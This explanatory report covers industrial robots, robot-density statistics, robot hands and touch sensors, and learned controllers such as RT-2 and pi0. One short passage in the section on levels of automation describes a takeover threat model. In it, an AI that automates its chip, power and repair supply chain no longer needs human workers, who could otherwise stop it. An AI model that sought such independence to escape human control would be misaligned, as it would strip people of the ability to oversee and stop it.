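# Robot dexterity and factory automation: how far AI can run physical production without people

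## What robots do in factories today, and what people still do

Factory automation means using machines for production work that people would otherwise do by hand. Much of it involves no robots. A bottling machine, for example, runs by itself but does only the job it was designed for. An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that a factory can reprogram for different jobs.

Under the usual definition, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), an industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or ...", either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and used for automation in an industrial environment. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, uses nearly the same definition for its statistics. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains the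 terms. An axis is a direction in which the robot can turn or slide. A manipulator is a chain of jointed segments, not including the end effector (the gripper, welding gun or other tool at the tip). "Automatically controlled" means that the robot follows a task program, a stored set of instructions for its motions and for other actions such as closing the gripper. "Reprogrammable" means that the factory can change those motions without altering the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means that it can adapt the robot to a different application by altering the mechanism.

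Under this definition, an arm that a person steers with a joystick is not working as an industrial robot. ISO classes remote-controlled manipulators separately, as "robotic devices". Carts that move parts around a warehouse are service robots. When a cart carries an arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot.

Robots load and unload other machines, stack pallets and pack boxes. IFR calls this work handling. In handling, the robot brings a part to the machine that performs the main operation and takes it away afterwards. Robots also weld and solder, spray paint, apply glue or sealant, and cut, grind and polish. They do some assembly, such as driving screws and setting rivets, and in chip factories they carry silicon wafers between process machines.

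### Fixed programs and reactive control

A spot-welding station in a car plant shows how a fixed program works. Clamps hold the steel panels in the same position for every car. An engineer records the weld points, either by guiding the arm to each one with a handheld control unit or by working them out in a simulation. The controller then replays the same path for each car. Sensors in the robot's joints measure their angles, and the controller uses these readings to correct the motors until the arm reaches the programmed position. But those sensors don't detect the panel, so if a clamp slips and the panel sits five millimetres to the left, the arm still welds in the old place.

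Fixed programs are fast, precise and easy to predict. Most of their cost comes from the equipment around the robot, such as the clamps, trays and feeders that present every part in the same way, and from the engineers who design this equipment and redesign it when the product changes. Müller reports that the share of companies using robots is still rather small. Many smaller firms lack the skills in machine vision and process design that a robot station requires. They depend on system integrators, companies that build complete stations around a robot, and Müller calls the supply of these integrators "quite often the bottleneck".

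Reactive control adjusts a robot's motion using sensor readings of its surroundings. In a simple version, a camera photographs a part on a conveyor, software works out the part's position and angle, and the controller shifts the stored path to match. A version with tighter feedback uses a force sensor in the wrist. As the arm pushes a pin into a hole, the sensor measures the sideways force many times a second, and the controller moves the pin slightly until it slides in.

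Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, are another example. They made up 9.9% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2022. IFR's *Industrial Robots* describes models with sensors in the base or joints that measure force and speed and keep both below set limits if the arm touches a worker. But an engineer decided beforehand which signal matters and how the robot should respond, and being able to stop safely on contact doesn't help a robot untangle a cable. Fixed and reactive control therefore differ in degree, according to how much variation in the parts and surroundings a robot can handle before someone has to step in.

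### How many robots there are

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than in 2024 and more than double the number in 2018, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 robots that year. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%. The United States came second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan. IFR expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

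A few industries buy most new robots. In 2024, according to Müller, electronics makers bought 24% of them, the car industry 23%, and makers of metal goods and machinery 16%. Food and drink makers bought 4%.

The 5 million is an estimate. For every country except Japan, IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that each robot works for exactly that long. Müller acknowledges that this method is rough. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the true average might be nearer 15 years, while some of the cheap robots now entering the market probably last less than five, so the real stock could be higher or lower than 5 million.

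IFR compares countries of different sizes by robot density, which is the stock of robots divided by the number of people who work in manufacturing. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) reported in November that the world average is now 152 robots per 10,000 employees, against 1,066 in South Korea. That is about one robot for every 66 workers worldwide and one for every nine in South Korea. *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, an article from the Spanish trade publisher Interempresas, gives figures for more countries.

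| Country or region | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Workers per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | about 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | about 11 |
| Germany | 469 | about 21 |
| Japan | 452 | about 22 |
| United States | 323 | about 31 |
| European Union | 240 | about 42 |
| China | 193 | about 52 |
| World | 152 | about 66 |

So even in the country with the most robots for its workforce, people in manufacturing outnumber them nine to one.

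### Why the count does not measure automation

Robot density is too unreliable to serve "as a measure for the degree of automation", as IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robots* describes it, partly because it depends on worker counts that can be heavily revised. For 2023, IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave China 470 robots per 10,000 employees, third in the world. A year later, IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* used updated Chinese labour statistics and gave 166 for 2024. It described this as a 17% rise, so the 2023 figure on the new basis must have been about 142. China's figure fell because the updated statistics counted many more workers, not because the country had fewer robots. The world average for 2024 also changed, from 177 to 132, between two IFR publications. South Korea's figure rose from 1,012 for 2023 to 1,220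 for 2024 and then fell to 1,066, while Korean factories went on installing roughly 30,000 robots a year.

The robot count also omits some automated equipment. Müller explains that IFR generally excludes dedicated machines, which are controlled by a larger machine and serve only that machine. Examples include loaders that belong to a machine tool, machines that place components on circuit boards, and automated storage systems. An electronics plant could therefore place every component by machine without adding to the robot count.

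Robot density also doesn't measure how much work each robot does. A welding arm that runs three shifts counts the same as an arm that stacks boxes for two hours a day. Density rises when a factory lays people off because orders have fallen, even though it has automated nothing. And a world average of 66 workers per robot combines car body shops full of robots with clothing factories that have none, so it does not mean that robots do one sixty-seventh of the work. Finding the real share would require listing the tasks in each plant and recording which of them still take human hours.

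### The work that people still do

No single list fits every factory, but the same kinds of work turn up in plant after plant.

Much of the work people still do is getting parts ready for machines. Screws, brackets and plastic mouldings arrive jumbled in boxes. A vibrating feeder can line up small rigid parts, but it usually suits only one kind, so when there are many kinds, people pick them out of bins and set them in trays. Cables and cloth are harder to handle. Six numbers describe where a rigid bracket is, three for position and three for angle, but a cable can lie in endlessly many shapes and changes shape as soon as a gripper closes on it. People therefore route most wiring, press in flexible seals and guide fabric through sewing machines.

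Final assembly combines these difficulties. Car makers use robots heavily to weld and paint bodies, but rely on people to fit much of the wiring, hoses and interior trim, often reaching into spaces they can barely see. The order of work changes from car to car, depending on the options the buyer chose.

Other human work happens only now and then. During a changeover, when a line switches to a new product, somebody swaps the clamps and grippers, loads the new programs, runs a few trial pieces and adjusts the setup until they measure correctly. Technicians replace worn belts and failing sensors, and they often spend longer finding the fault than fixing it. Cameras check for the defects that engineers have set them up to detect, while people judge doubtful scratches and notice when a motor sounds wrong. People also deal with exceptions, such as two parts sticking together, a label peeling off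 and covering a sensor, or a gripper dropping a screw into the mechanism.

These occasional jobs may take few hours compared with the production they support, but they keep people in the building, because a line with a jammed feeder stays stopped until someone clears it. A factory can therefore automate nearly all its working hours and still be unable to run for a week without people. Lights-out factories run for long periods with no workers on the floor, but they are exceptions that depend on products that suit automation and on careful preparation.

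Makers of humanoid robots want them to do this remaining work, much of which takes place in spaces designed for people. There are still very few humanoids compared with the 5 million robots already in factories. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids need human-level dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce, and they have to match the cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs of ordinary automation to compete with it.

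### Moravec's paradox

Picking a bracket out of a box is harder to automate than calculating the stresses inside it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it had proved comparatively easy to get computers to do tasks that people find intellectually hard, such as playing draughts well or passing an intelligence test, but very hard to get them to do things a one-year-old can, such as recognising objects and moving among them.

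Moravec argued that natural selection has built large, efficient parts of the brain for seeing, balancing and grasping because animals have been doing these things for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning evolved recently. People notice the effort of reasoning because they are not especially good at it, and overlook the far larger amount of processing needed to pick up a cup.

This also makes manual skill hard to write down. Someone fitting a connector feels it catch, tilts it slightly and pushes again, but would struggle to say how far they tilted it or why. A chess program starts with a complete description of the board and every legal move, but a robot reaching into a bin has to work out what is there from a partial view, then cope with friction, hidden edges and parts that shift when touched.

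The paradox describes which problems turned out to be hard, not a limit on what machines can do. Better sensors, hands and training may solve those problems. Still, the paradox is a reason not to assume that an AI system that can design a gearbox can also assemble one.

### From one task to a supply chain

People often conflate a robot that did something once with a factory that runs itself. To separate the two, this section uses five levels of automation, each of which includes the work of the level below it.

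1. One task: a robot picks up a bracket and places it on a fixture.
2. One station: it does this all shift, at the required speed, with parts arriving and the usual mishaps included.
3. One line: many stations work in sequence, and a long stop at any of them eventually halts the rest.
4. One factory: the lines run together with deliveries, storage, inspection, changeovers and repairs.
5. One supply chain: all the factories, mines, power plants and transport links behind a product operate, including those that make the machines and spare parts for the others.

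Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next, because each level adds work that people did at the level below. For instance, a demonstration of the bracket task usually begins after someone has filled the box.

The top of the scale matters for AI safety because AI systems run on physical hardware. If an AI needs human workers to make its chips, supply its electricity and repair its machines, they could in principle stop it by refusing to do that work. An AI that could do all of that work with robots would no longer need people for it, and so would have one less reason to keep them alive or cooperative.

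## Robot arms, grippers, hands and the sense of touch

Even the simplest job on that scale, putting one bracket on a fixture, needs hardware that can reach the bracket, hold it and set it down without damaging it.

### From motor to arm

Each joint of a robot arm contains an electric motor. Small electric motors spin fast with little torque (twisting force), but a joint has to turn slowly with a lot of torque. A precision gearbox called a reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. If the motor runs at 3,000 revolutions a minute and the reducer's ratio is 100 to 1, the joint turns at 30 revolutions a minute with almost 100 times the torque, since some is lost to friction. A sensor called an encoder measures the joint's angle.

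The reducer also makes the arm hard to push. The motor's inertia felt at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio. At a ratio of 100 to 1, someone pushing on the arm works against 10,000 times the motor's own inertia, plus the friction in the gears.

Most industrial arms have six joints in a chain, one for each of the six numbers needed to specify a rigid part's position and angle. Small errors grow along the chain. If the shoulder joint is off by a hundredth of a degree, the tip of a one-metre arm is off by about 0.17 millimetres.

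One standard figure for an arm is its payload, the heaviest load it can carry, including the end effector, so a heavy hand leaves less capacity for the object. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a British research hand, weighs 4.3 kg with its forearm, according to Humanoid.Guide's *Shadow Dexterous Hand*, so an arm with a 5 kg payload could lift only 0.7 kg with it. Another standard figure is repeatability, how closely the arm returns to the same point when it repeats a command. For many industrial arms it is a few hundredths of a millimetre. Accuracy, how close the arm comes to a point specified by coordinates, is usually worse. Engineers can avoid this problem in fixed programs by guiding the arm to each point and recording it.

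### Why contact is harder than free motion

An arm moving through air can be a millimetre off without any harm. Once it touches something, the same error turns into force. How much force depends on the arm's stiffness, and the opposite of stiffness is compliance, how far a joint or arm yields when something pushes it. For small movements,

force = stiffness × displacement.

If a robot lowers a circuit board onto a steel table that is one millimetre higher than the height in its program, the arm keeps pushing towards a point one millimetre inside the steel. An arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per millimetre presses with 500 newtons, about the weight of 50 kg, and probably breaks the board, while an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre presses with 1 newton, the weight of a small apple. The stiff arm could press that gently only if the programmed height were accurate to within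 0.002 millimetres, which is finer than the arm can repeat its own movements.

Compliance also makes an arm easier to push out of position. A 1 kg tool makes the soft arm sag by almost a centimetre. A controller can correct for a known weight, but a drill biting into metal would still push the arm aside. Drilling therefore needs a stiff arm, although a soft one makes it easier to fit parts together.

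Engineers can put a spring or a rubber block between the wrist and the gripper, or they can use a force sensor and reactive control to make a stiff arm behave softly. But the controller takes time to respond. In a delay of five milliseconds, an arm moving at 100 millimetres a second travels half a millimetre, which produces a force of 250 newtons if the stiffness is 500 newtons per millimetre. Robots therefore tend to slow down before they touch anything, which lengthens the cycle time.

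Friction adds to the difficulty because a pin that enters a hole slightly tilted can wedge, and pushing harder then wedges it more tightly. The gripper also often hides the point of contact from the camera.

### Suction cups and two-fingered grippers

A suction cup's pull is the pressure difference across it times the area it seals. A cup 40 millimetres across, with the pressure inside 60 kilopascals below the pressure outside, pulls with about 75 newtons. In theory that holds 7 kg, but engineers plan for much less because the arm jerks and the seal leaks. The cup needs only one smooth, airtight patch, so it works on boxes, glass and sheet metal but fails on mesh or loose cable. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction cups evolved together until cups became the quickest way to pick them up. Brooks, whose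 companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory and warehouse robots, is a critic of the current humanoid boom.

A two-fingered gripper squeezes a part between its jaws and holds it by friction. One motor or air cylinder moves both jaws. To lift 1 kg of a material with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each jaw has to press with about 10 newtons. If oil cuts the coefficient to 0.1, each jaw needs about 50 newtons, which may crush a delicate part. Brooks dates the design to the mid-1960s and says it is still the dominant form of robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties, largely because factories choose jaws to fit the part.

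*Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, a blog post on hand design, says a gripper that only opens and closes is enough for "an incredibly wide range of tasks" and points to demonstrations by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot controllers. But such a gripper can't roll a screw between its fingertips, or hold a drill and pull the trigger at the same time. To turn a part around, it usually has to put the part down and pick it up again, or pass it to a second arm.

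### Hands with many fingers

Hands with several jointed fingers are meant to do these things. The SharpaWave, from the Singapore company Sharpa, has five fingers and 22 active degrees of freedom, each with its own drive. Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* lists its price as $50,000 and its fingertip force as more than 20 newtons.

A human hand has about 20 to 22 functional degrees of freedom, according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a survey of the hands on show at a Shanghai AI fair in July. More than 20 companies exhibited robot hands there, and the most elaborate had 38 degrees of freedom, so robot hands no longer lag behind human ones on this measure.

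Choosing where to put the motors is harder. In a tendon-driven hand, cables run from motors in the forearm to the fingers. This keeps the fingers slim and leaves room for strong motors, but cables stretch and fray. The Shadow hand works this way. Its 20 drives move 24 joints, partly because the two end joints of each finger bend together (Shadow Robot, *Shadow Dexterous Hand Technical Specification*, 2022). Direct-drive hands have a small motor at each joint. This avoids cables but puts delicate motors and gears in the part of the robot that gets knocked most. Other hands use linkages, rigid rods that are sturdy but usually allow fewer independent movements. Sharpa does not disclose which type of drive it uses.

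The table adds a cheaper tendon-driven hand from Humanoid.Guide's *DexMano D22-PRO* and a direct-drive one from Gasgoo's survey.

| Hand | Drive | Degrees of freedom | Price | Listed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | Tendons | 20 | – | 4 kg |
| DexMano D22-PRO | Tendons | 22 | $30,000 | 8 kg |
| Linker Hand O30 | Motor at each joint | 20 | – | 30 kg |
| SharpaWave | Undisclosed | 22 | $50,000 | 40 kg |

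The strengths are hard to compare, since a hand can carry far more hanging from hooked fingers than it can pinch between two fingertips. Prices vary even more than the table suggests. University researchers have published plans for a hand called CRAFT that costs $600 and can pick up a raspberry. Competition among Chinese suppliers is also lowering commercial prices. However, Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that hand makers have not yet shown that their products can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

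### How long hands last

Some of the most specific figures on how long robot hands last come from China, where companies began moving humanoids into factories in earnest in 2026. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), an article in the business newspaper Yicai, quotes a manager at a robot company who said that a pair of hands from the supplier Inspire Robots broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. The pair cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), and the manager thought the failure forgivable at that price. Inspire replied that the case was exceptional and that its hands had survived up to a million cycles in tests under load.

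Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse-automation company Geek+, gave 彭's newspaper a less extreme estimate. He said that simple hands with few degrees of freedom from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so such a hand lasts one to two months. Two-fingered grippers have almost no such problem, but they can't handle the variety of goods in a large warehouse. Geek+ chose a three-fingered hand, which left more room for sturdy motors and well-routed cables.

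Zhang Zhengtao, the chairman of a Chinese hand maker, estimates that hands with many joints and touch sensors cost from over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) to several hundred thousand, and last between a few weeks and three months in continuous industrial use (杨, 2026, *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*). A $14,000 hand that lasts ten weeks costs about $1,400 a week, and most humanoids have two. Zhang has a reason to stress the problem, because the company's new hand has tendons that a technician can replace in three minutes, but Dong's estimate is similar. Quick repairs would make short-lived parts much less costly, but people will have to do them until robots can.

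Results from makers' own tests look better. Honda reports more than 450,000 cycles for its multi-fingered hand, but only 24,000 of those involved lifting a 5 kg weight. At Dong's rate of work, the hand would complete those 24,000 lifts in three days at most. Honda's figure is the number of cycles completed in testing, so the hand may last longer.

Tesla has run into the same problem with its humanoid, Optimus. In 2024 it showed a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as before, with all the motors moved into the forearm and a soft layer covering the fingers and palm (The Decoder, *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*). By August 2026 Tesla was building several hundred robots a week. But the hands were fragile, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).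 Most of the robots were used for testing and data collection, and Tesla still had to develop a more durable version to sell.

On an earnings call in October, a Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware, along with custom gears whose reliability was still in doubt. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but withstand constant wear, since they can't heal as skin does. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, adds that Tesla must also make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. In early December, a Tesla video showed an Optimus hand fitting a part into a watch and picking up a raspberry. 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, takes it to be a concept video, so it is weak evidence of what the hand can do, and it doesn't show how durable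 the hand is.

### Touch sensors and human skin

The simplest way for a robot to sense contact is to measure how hard its motors are working, but friction in the reducers makes the reading less accurate. A force sensor in the wrist is more precise. It contains small strips whose electrical resistance changes as the metal around them bends. These changes are used to calculate the total force and twist on the hand, but they don't show which finger is touching what.

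To give a robot hand a sense of touch, engineers cover the fingers with arrays of small sensors. Some contain a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, and others measure the shrinking gap between two charged plates. Magnetic sensors track a tiny magnet in soft rubber and can also measure sideways forces, which helps to detect slipping. Camera-based sensors use a small camera inside the fingertip to view the back of a soft gel pad. When the pad presses on a screw, the image shows the shape of the thread. These sensors give the finest detail, but they take up space, and the gel wears down.

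Brooks cites research by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson that found about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Honda's hand has 288 channels of touch sensing and a force sensor in each fingertip, and a hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 sensors, according to Gasgoo. The SharpaWave comes much closer to the human hand at the fingertips, which each have a camera and more than 1,000 "tactile pixels", according to 박.

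These counts compare different things. Humans have several kinds of receptors, some of which respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. A camera that takes a few dozen pictures a second would miss much of that vibration. But some robot sensors are very sensitive, and one hand in Gasgoo's survey detects 0.01 newtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. Coverage is the bigger gap, since people also feel with the sides of their fingers, their palms and their forearms, where most robots have few sensors or none.

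### Is the body or the controller the limit?

People can do skilled work through crude manipulators. Technicians in nuclear laboratories have long handled radioactive material with mechanical pincers from behind thick glass. Surgeons stitch tissue with the da Vinci surgical robot, whose tools have two small jaws. For most of the robot's history, surgeons could not feel the force at the tip through it and judged that force by watching the tissue stretch. Some argue that if a person can do a job through a simple tool and a camera, the hardware is good enough for that job, and a robot that fails at it needs a better controller.

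I find no flaw in that step, but it only covers jobs that operators actually manage.

 

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, says that today's operators lack force feedback at the wrist, a sense of touch, and finger control much finer than opening and closing when they record training data for robots. Judging from videos, he estimates that the resulting robots are precise to within one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, where the camera can see the grip and the forces are small, but far too coarse for plugging in a connector. Surgeons work much more precisely, so part of the problem may be cheap remote-control equipment. Operators also have a lifetime of experience handling things with their own hands, which a controller trained on the recordings lacks.

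Brooks builds on this last point by arguing that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks therefore thinks companies that train robots on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data, and he expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

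Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Johansson's laboratory. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. She still lights it, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand, even though she had no chance to practise with numb fingers. The videos therefore support the claim that touch makes such work much faster, which is weaker than the claim Brooks makes. That difference in speed could still determine whether a robot is worth buying for a factory.

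The comparison with speech and text is also weaker than it looks. Brooks acknowledges that language models learn their basic units of text, and the numbers that represent them, from data. A controller might likewise learn to use raw signals from touch sensors without anyone first working out how human touch is organised. But it would still need those signals, which video doesn't contain.

Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether dexterous robots need touch. Physical Intelligence's demonstrations show how much a robot can do with simple grippers, while other groups are adding touch. In 2025 Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel the forces at their joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks calls this a step beyond purely visual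 data. At a trade show in January 2026, a Sharpa robot with touch-sensing fingertips picked single cards from a deck and played a card game with visitors. Nobody reported testing the same robot with its touch sensors switched off, so the demonstration doesn't show that it needed touch.

Zhang, the hand maker, thinks control is also a problem because the industry has no mature way to make a hand with 20 or 30 degrees of freedom do useful work. A robot that can hold a screwdriver steadily may still be unable to turn a screw with it.

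To find out why a robot fails at a job, such as fitting a connector, a factory could have a skilled operator control it remotely, using the same cameras and hand. If the operator can do the job at the speed of the line, the controller needs work. Otherwise, the fault lies in the hand, its sensors or the remote-control equipment. The trial would not reveal wear, which only shows up after weeks of use.

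## How a learned controller turns camera images and instructions into movement

If that trial points to the controller, the fault is in the software that decides, many times a second, where each joint should go next. In fixed programs and reactive control, an engineer makes those choices in advance. A learned controller is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's output matches recorded robot movements, most of which come from people operating robots by remote control. Engineers don't have to write a rule for handling a bracket that lands upside down, but this also means there is no written rule to inspect afterwards.

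The usual design is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Suppose a two-armed robot has the instruction "put the bracket on the fixture". One pass through the VLA goes like this:

1. Each camera takes a picture. There is usually one camera facing the table and one on each wrist. The encoders in the joints report their angles.
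2. The software cuts each picture into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the instruction and the joint angles become tokens too.
3. A vision-language model processes all the tokens together. This is a network that has already learned, from pictures and text on the web, to describe images and answer questions about them. It can therefore connect the word "bracket" with the patches that show one.
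4. The VLA outputs target positions for the joints or the grippers.
5. A simple motor controller drives the joints towards those targets, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Step 3 is the reason for the design. No company can record a robot handling every kind of object, but the web has pictures and descriptions of most kinds.

### RT-2: movements written as text

Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" with RT-2 in July 2023. A vision-language model already produces text one token at a time, so the developers wrote robot movements as text strings of numbers and trained the model to respond to an instruction with the right string. *RT-2* (Chebotar and Yu, 2023) gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217".

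The first number flags whether to continue or end the attempt. For each of the other seven, RT-2 divides the range of possible values into 256 equal bins and outputs a bin number. If the ranges for movement and rotation are symmetrical around zero, the string decodes as follows.

| Numbers | What they set | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or end | A flag |
| 128, 91, 241 | Change in the gripper's position along three axes | Almost none; a moderate move in the negative direction; nearly the largest possible move in the positive direction |
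| 5, 101, 127 | Change in the gripper's rotation about three axes | Nearly the largest possible turn in the negative direction; a small turn the same way; almost none |
| 217 | Gripper opening | About 85% of the way along its range |

The bins are fairly fine. If one movement could cover up to 10 centimetres in either direction, each bin would be 0.8 millimetres wide.

The web training helped most with objects, backgrounds and rooms the robot had never encountered. In those tests, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, which lacked that training. It could also follow an instruction to move a banana to the sum of two plus one. The web training helped it choose which object to pick up, but *RT-2*, the accompanying paper (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), found that the robot's physical skills did not extend beyond those in the robot recordings.

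RT-2 was also slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters and ran in a data centre, where it produced one to three movements a second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five a second.

### Predicting a second of movement at once

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) replaced RT-2's single movements with action chunks. π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, controlled robots at up to 50 commands a second. Each time it ran, it predicted a chunk of the next 50 commands, or one second of movement at that rate. For a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers, one command is 14 numbers, so a chunk has 700. Writing 700 numbers as text, one after another, would take far too long, so π0 had a second, smaller network called the action expert. This network used what the vision-language model had computed to produce the whole chunk together.

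Chunks also make the movement more consistent. If there are two good ways around an obstacle, a controller that chooses afresh every 20 milliseconds may start left, switch to the right and make no progress. But the robot does not react to new camera images while it carries out a chunk. A common compromise is to carry out only the first half of each chunk before computing a new one.

### Flow matching

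The two ways around the obstacle also cause a problem in training. Suppose −1 means going left, +1 means going right, and operators went each way half the time. A network trained to give the single answer with the smallest average squared error will output 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Flow matching avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into one of the plausible chunks.

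For each training example, the software takes a recorded chunk *A* and a set of random numbers *ε* of the same size. It picks a number *τ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*A*<sup>τ</sup> = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recorded chunk. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = E ‖ *v*<sub>θ</sub>(*A*<sup>τ</sup>, *o*, *τ*) − (*A* − *ε*) ‖²

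Here *o* is the observation (the images, instruction and joint angles), *v*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's output, and *θ* stands for the network's parameters. The bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the chunk, and E means the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of *τ*. The target, *A* − *ε*, is the change that would turn the noise into the recorded chunk. The network receives the current scene and a chunk partly mixed with noise, and learns in which direction to change each number to get closer to what an operator would have done.

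Suppose the recording is +1 and the noise is 0.2. Halfway, at *τ* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6 and the target is 0.8. Following the target for the remaining half adds 0.4, which brings the mixture to 1, the recorded value.

When the robot is working there is no recording, so the software starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the direction that the network gives:

*A*<sup>τ+δ</sup> = *A*<sup>τ</sup> + *δ v*<sub>θ</sub>(*A*<sup>τ</sup>, *o*, *τ*)

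π0 takes ten steps, with *δ* = 0.1. At first both sides of the obstacle are about equally plausible, so the network's output points between them. But as soon as the number leans to the right, the recordings that went right become the better match, and the later steps push it all the way to +1. Other noise would have ended at −1. Either path is fine, and the robot gets a whole one rather than the average of two.

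The π0 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, as *ε* − *A*. This must be a mistake, because with that sign, the paper's rule for generating a chunk would move the numbers away from the recorded movement. The code in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sign as here.

### Moving while the next chunk is computed

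A chunk takes time to compute. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured 76 milliseconds for a successor of π0, plus a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds over the local network, on a robot that needs a command every 20 milliseconds. If the robot waits for each new chunk, it moves for half a second, then stops for about a tenth of a second. The stops waste time and make the arm move differently from the recordings the neural network learned from.

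The obvious remedy, computing the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one, can make the arm jerk at the switch if the current chunk passes above an obstacle and the next one below it. Averaging the two again produces a path through the middle, where the obstacle is. When the researchers tried averaging with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, the arms shook badly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

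Their solution, real-time chunking, treats the new chunk like a photograph with a missing part. If computing the new chunk takes as long as six commands, the robot will carry out the next six commands of the old chunk in the meantime. The software therefore fixes those six as the start of the new chunk and uses flow matching to fill in a smooth continuation. The researchers compared this method with waiting and with averaging in 480 attempts at six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. With waiting, the robot became steadily slower as they added delay. Real-time chunking worked just as well with an extra 200 milliseconds as with none.

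The original method needs extra computation for every chunk. The later version by Black, Ren and colleagues moves this work into training, where the network receives the first few commands of a recorded chunk and learns to produce the rest. This cut the delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, and the robot made espresso and built cardboard boxes about as well and as fast as before.

A robot can move smoothly while following outdated commands. *FutureRTC* (2026) points out that the scene changes between the moment the camera captures it and the moment the robot carries out the chunk computed from that image. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and a new chunk every half second, the last command the robot takes from a chunk is based on an image 0.6 seconds old. A part on a conveyor moving at 100 millimetres a second travels six centimetres in that time. The robot will miss it unless the network has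 learned to anticipate the motion.

### π0.7

Physical Intelligence combined these methods in π0.7, which it announced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model has about 5 billion parameters, with roughly 4 billion in a vision-language model from Google and 860 million in the action expert. It receives images from up to four cameras, along with up to six earlier frames from each, spaced a second apart, as a short memory. It predicts 50 commands at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25. An H100, a data-centre chip, computes each chunk of 50 commands in 38 milliseconds in the simplest set-up and 127 at worst.

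π0.7 differs from earlier models mostly in its prompt. Earlier models received little more than a description of the task. A sample prompt for π0.7 gives the task (peel vegetables) and the current step (pick up the peeler), followed by labels for length (8,000 time steps, or 160 seconds at 50 steps a second), quality (5 out of 5) and mistakes (none).

The labels let the developers train on bad recordings as well as good ones. A network trained on careful and careless folding without labels produces something in between, whereas labels let it learn how the two differ. At run time, the developers always request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed and trained eight models, one with labels and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and all of them. The models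 with labels kept improving as worse data was added, while those without could get worse.

The prompt can also contain subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see at the end of the current step. An instruction to open the fridge door doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, but an image can show it. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces these images in 1.25 seconds on four H100 GPUs. It makes new ones every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes, while the arms keep moving. The images were critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because the developers had recorded only the reverse task.

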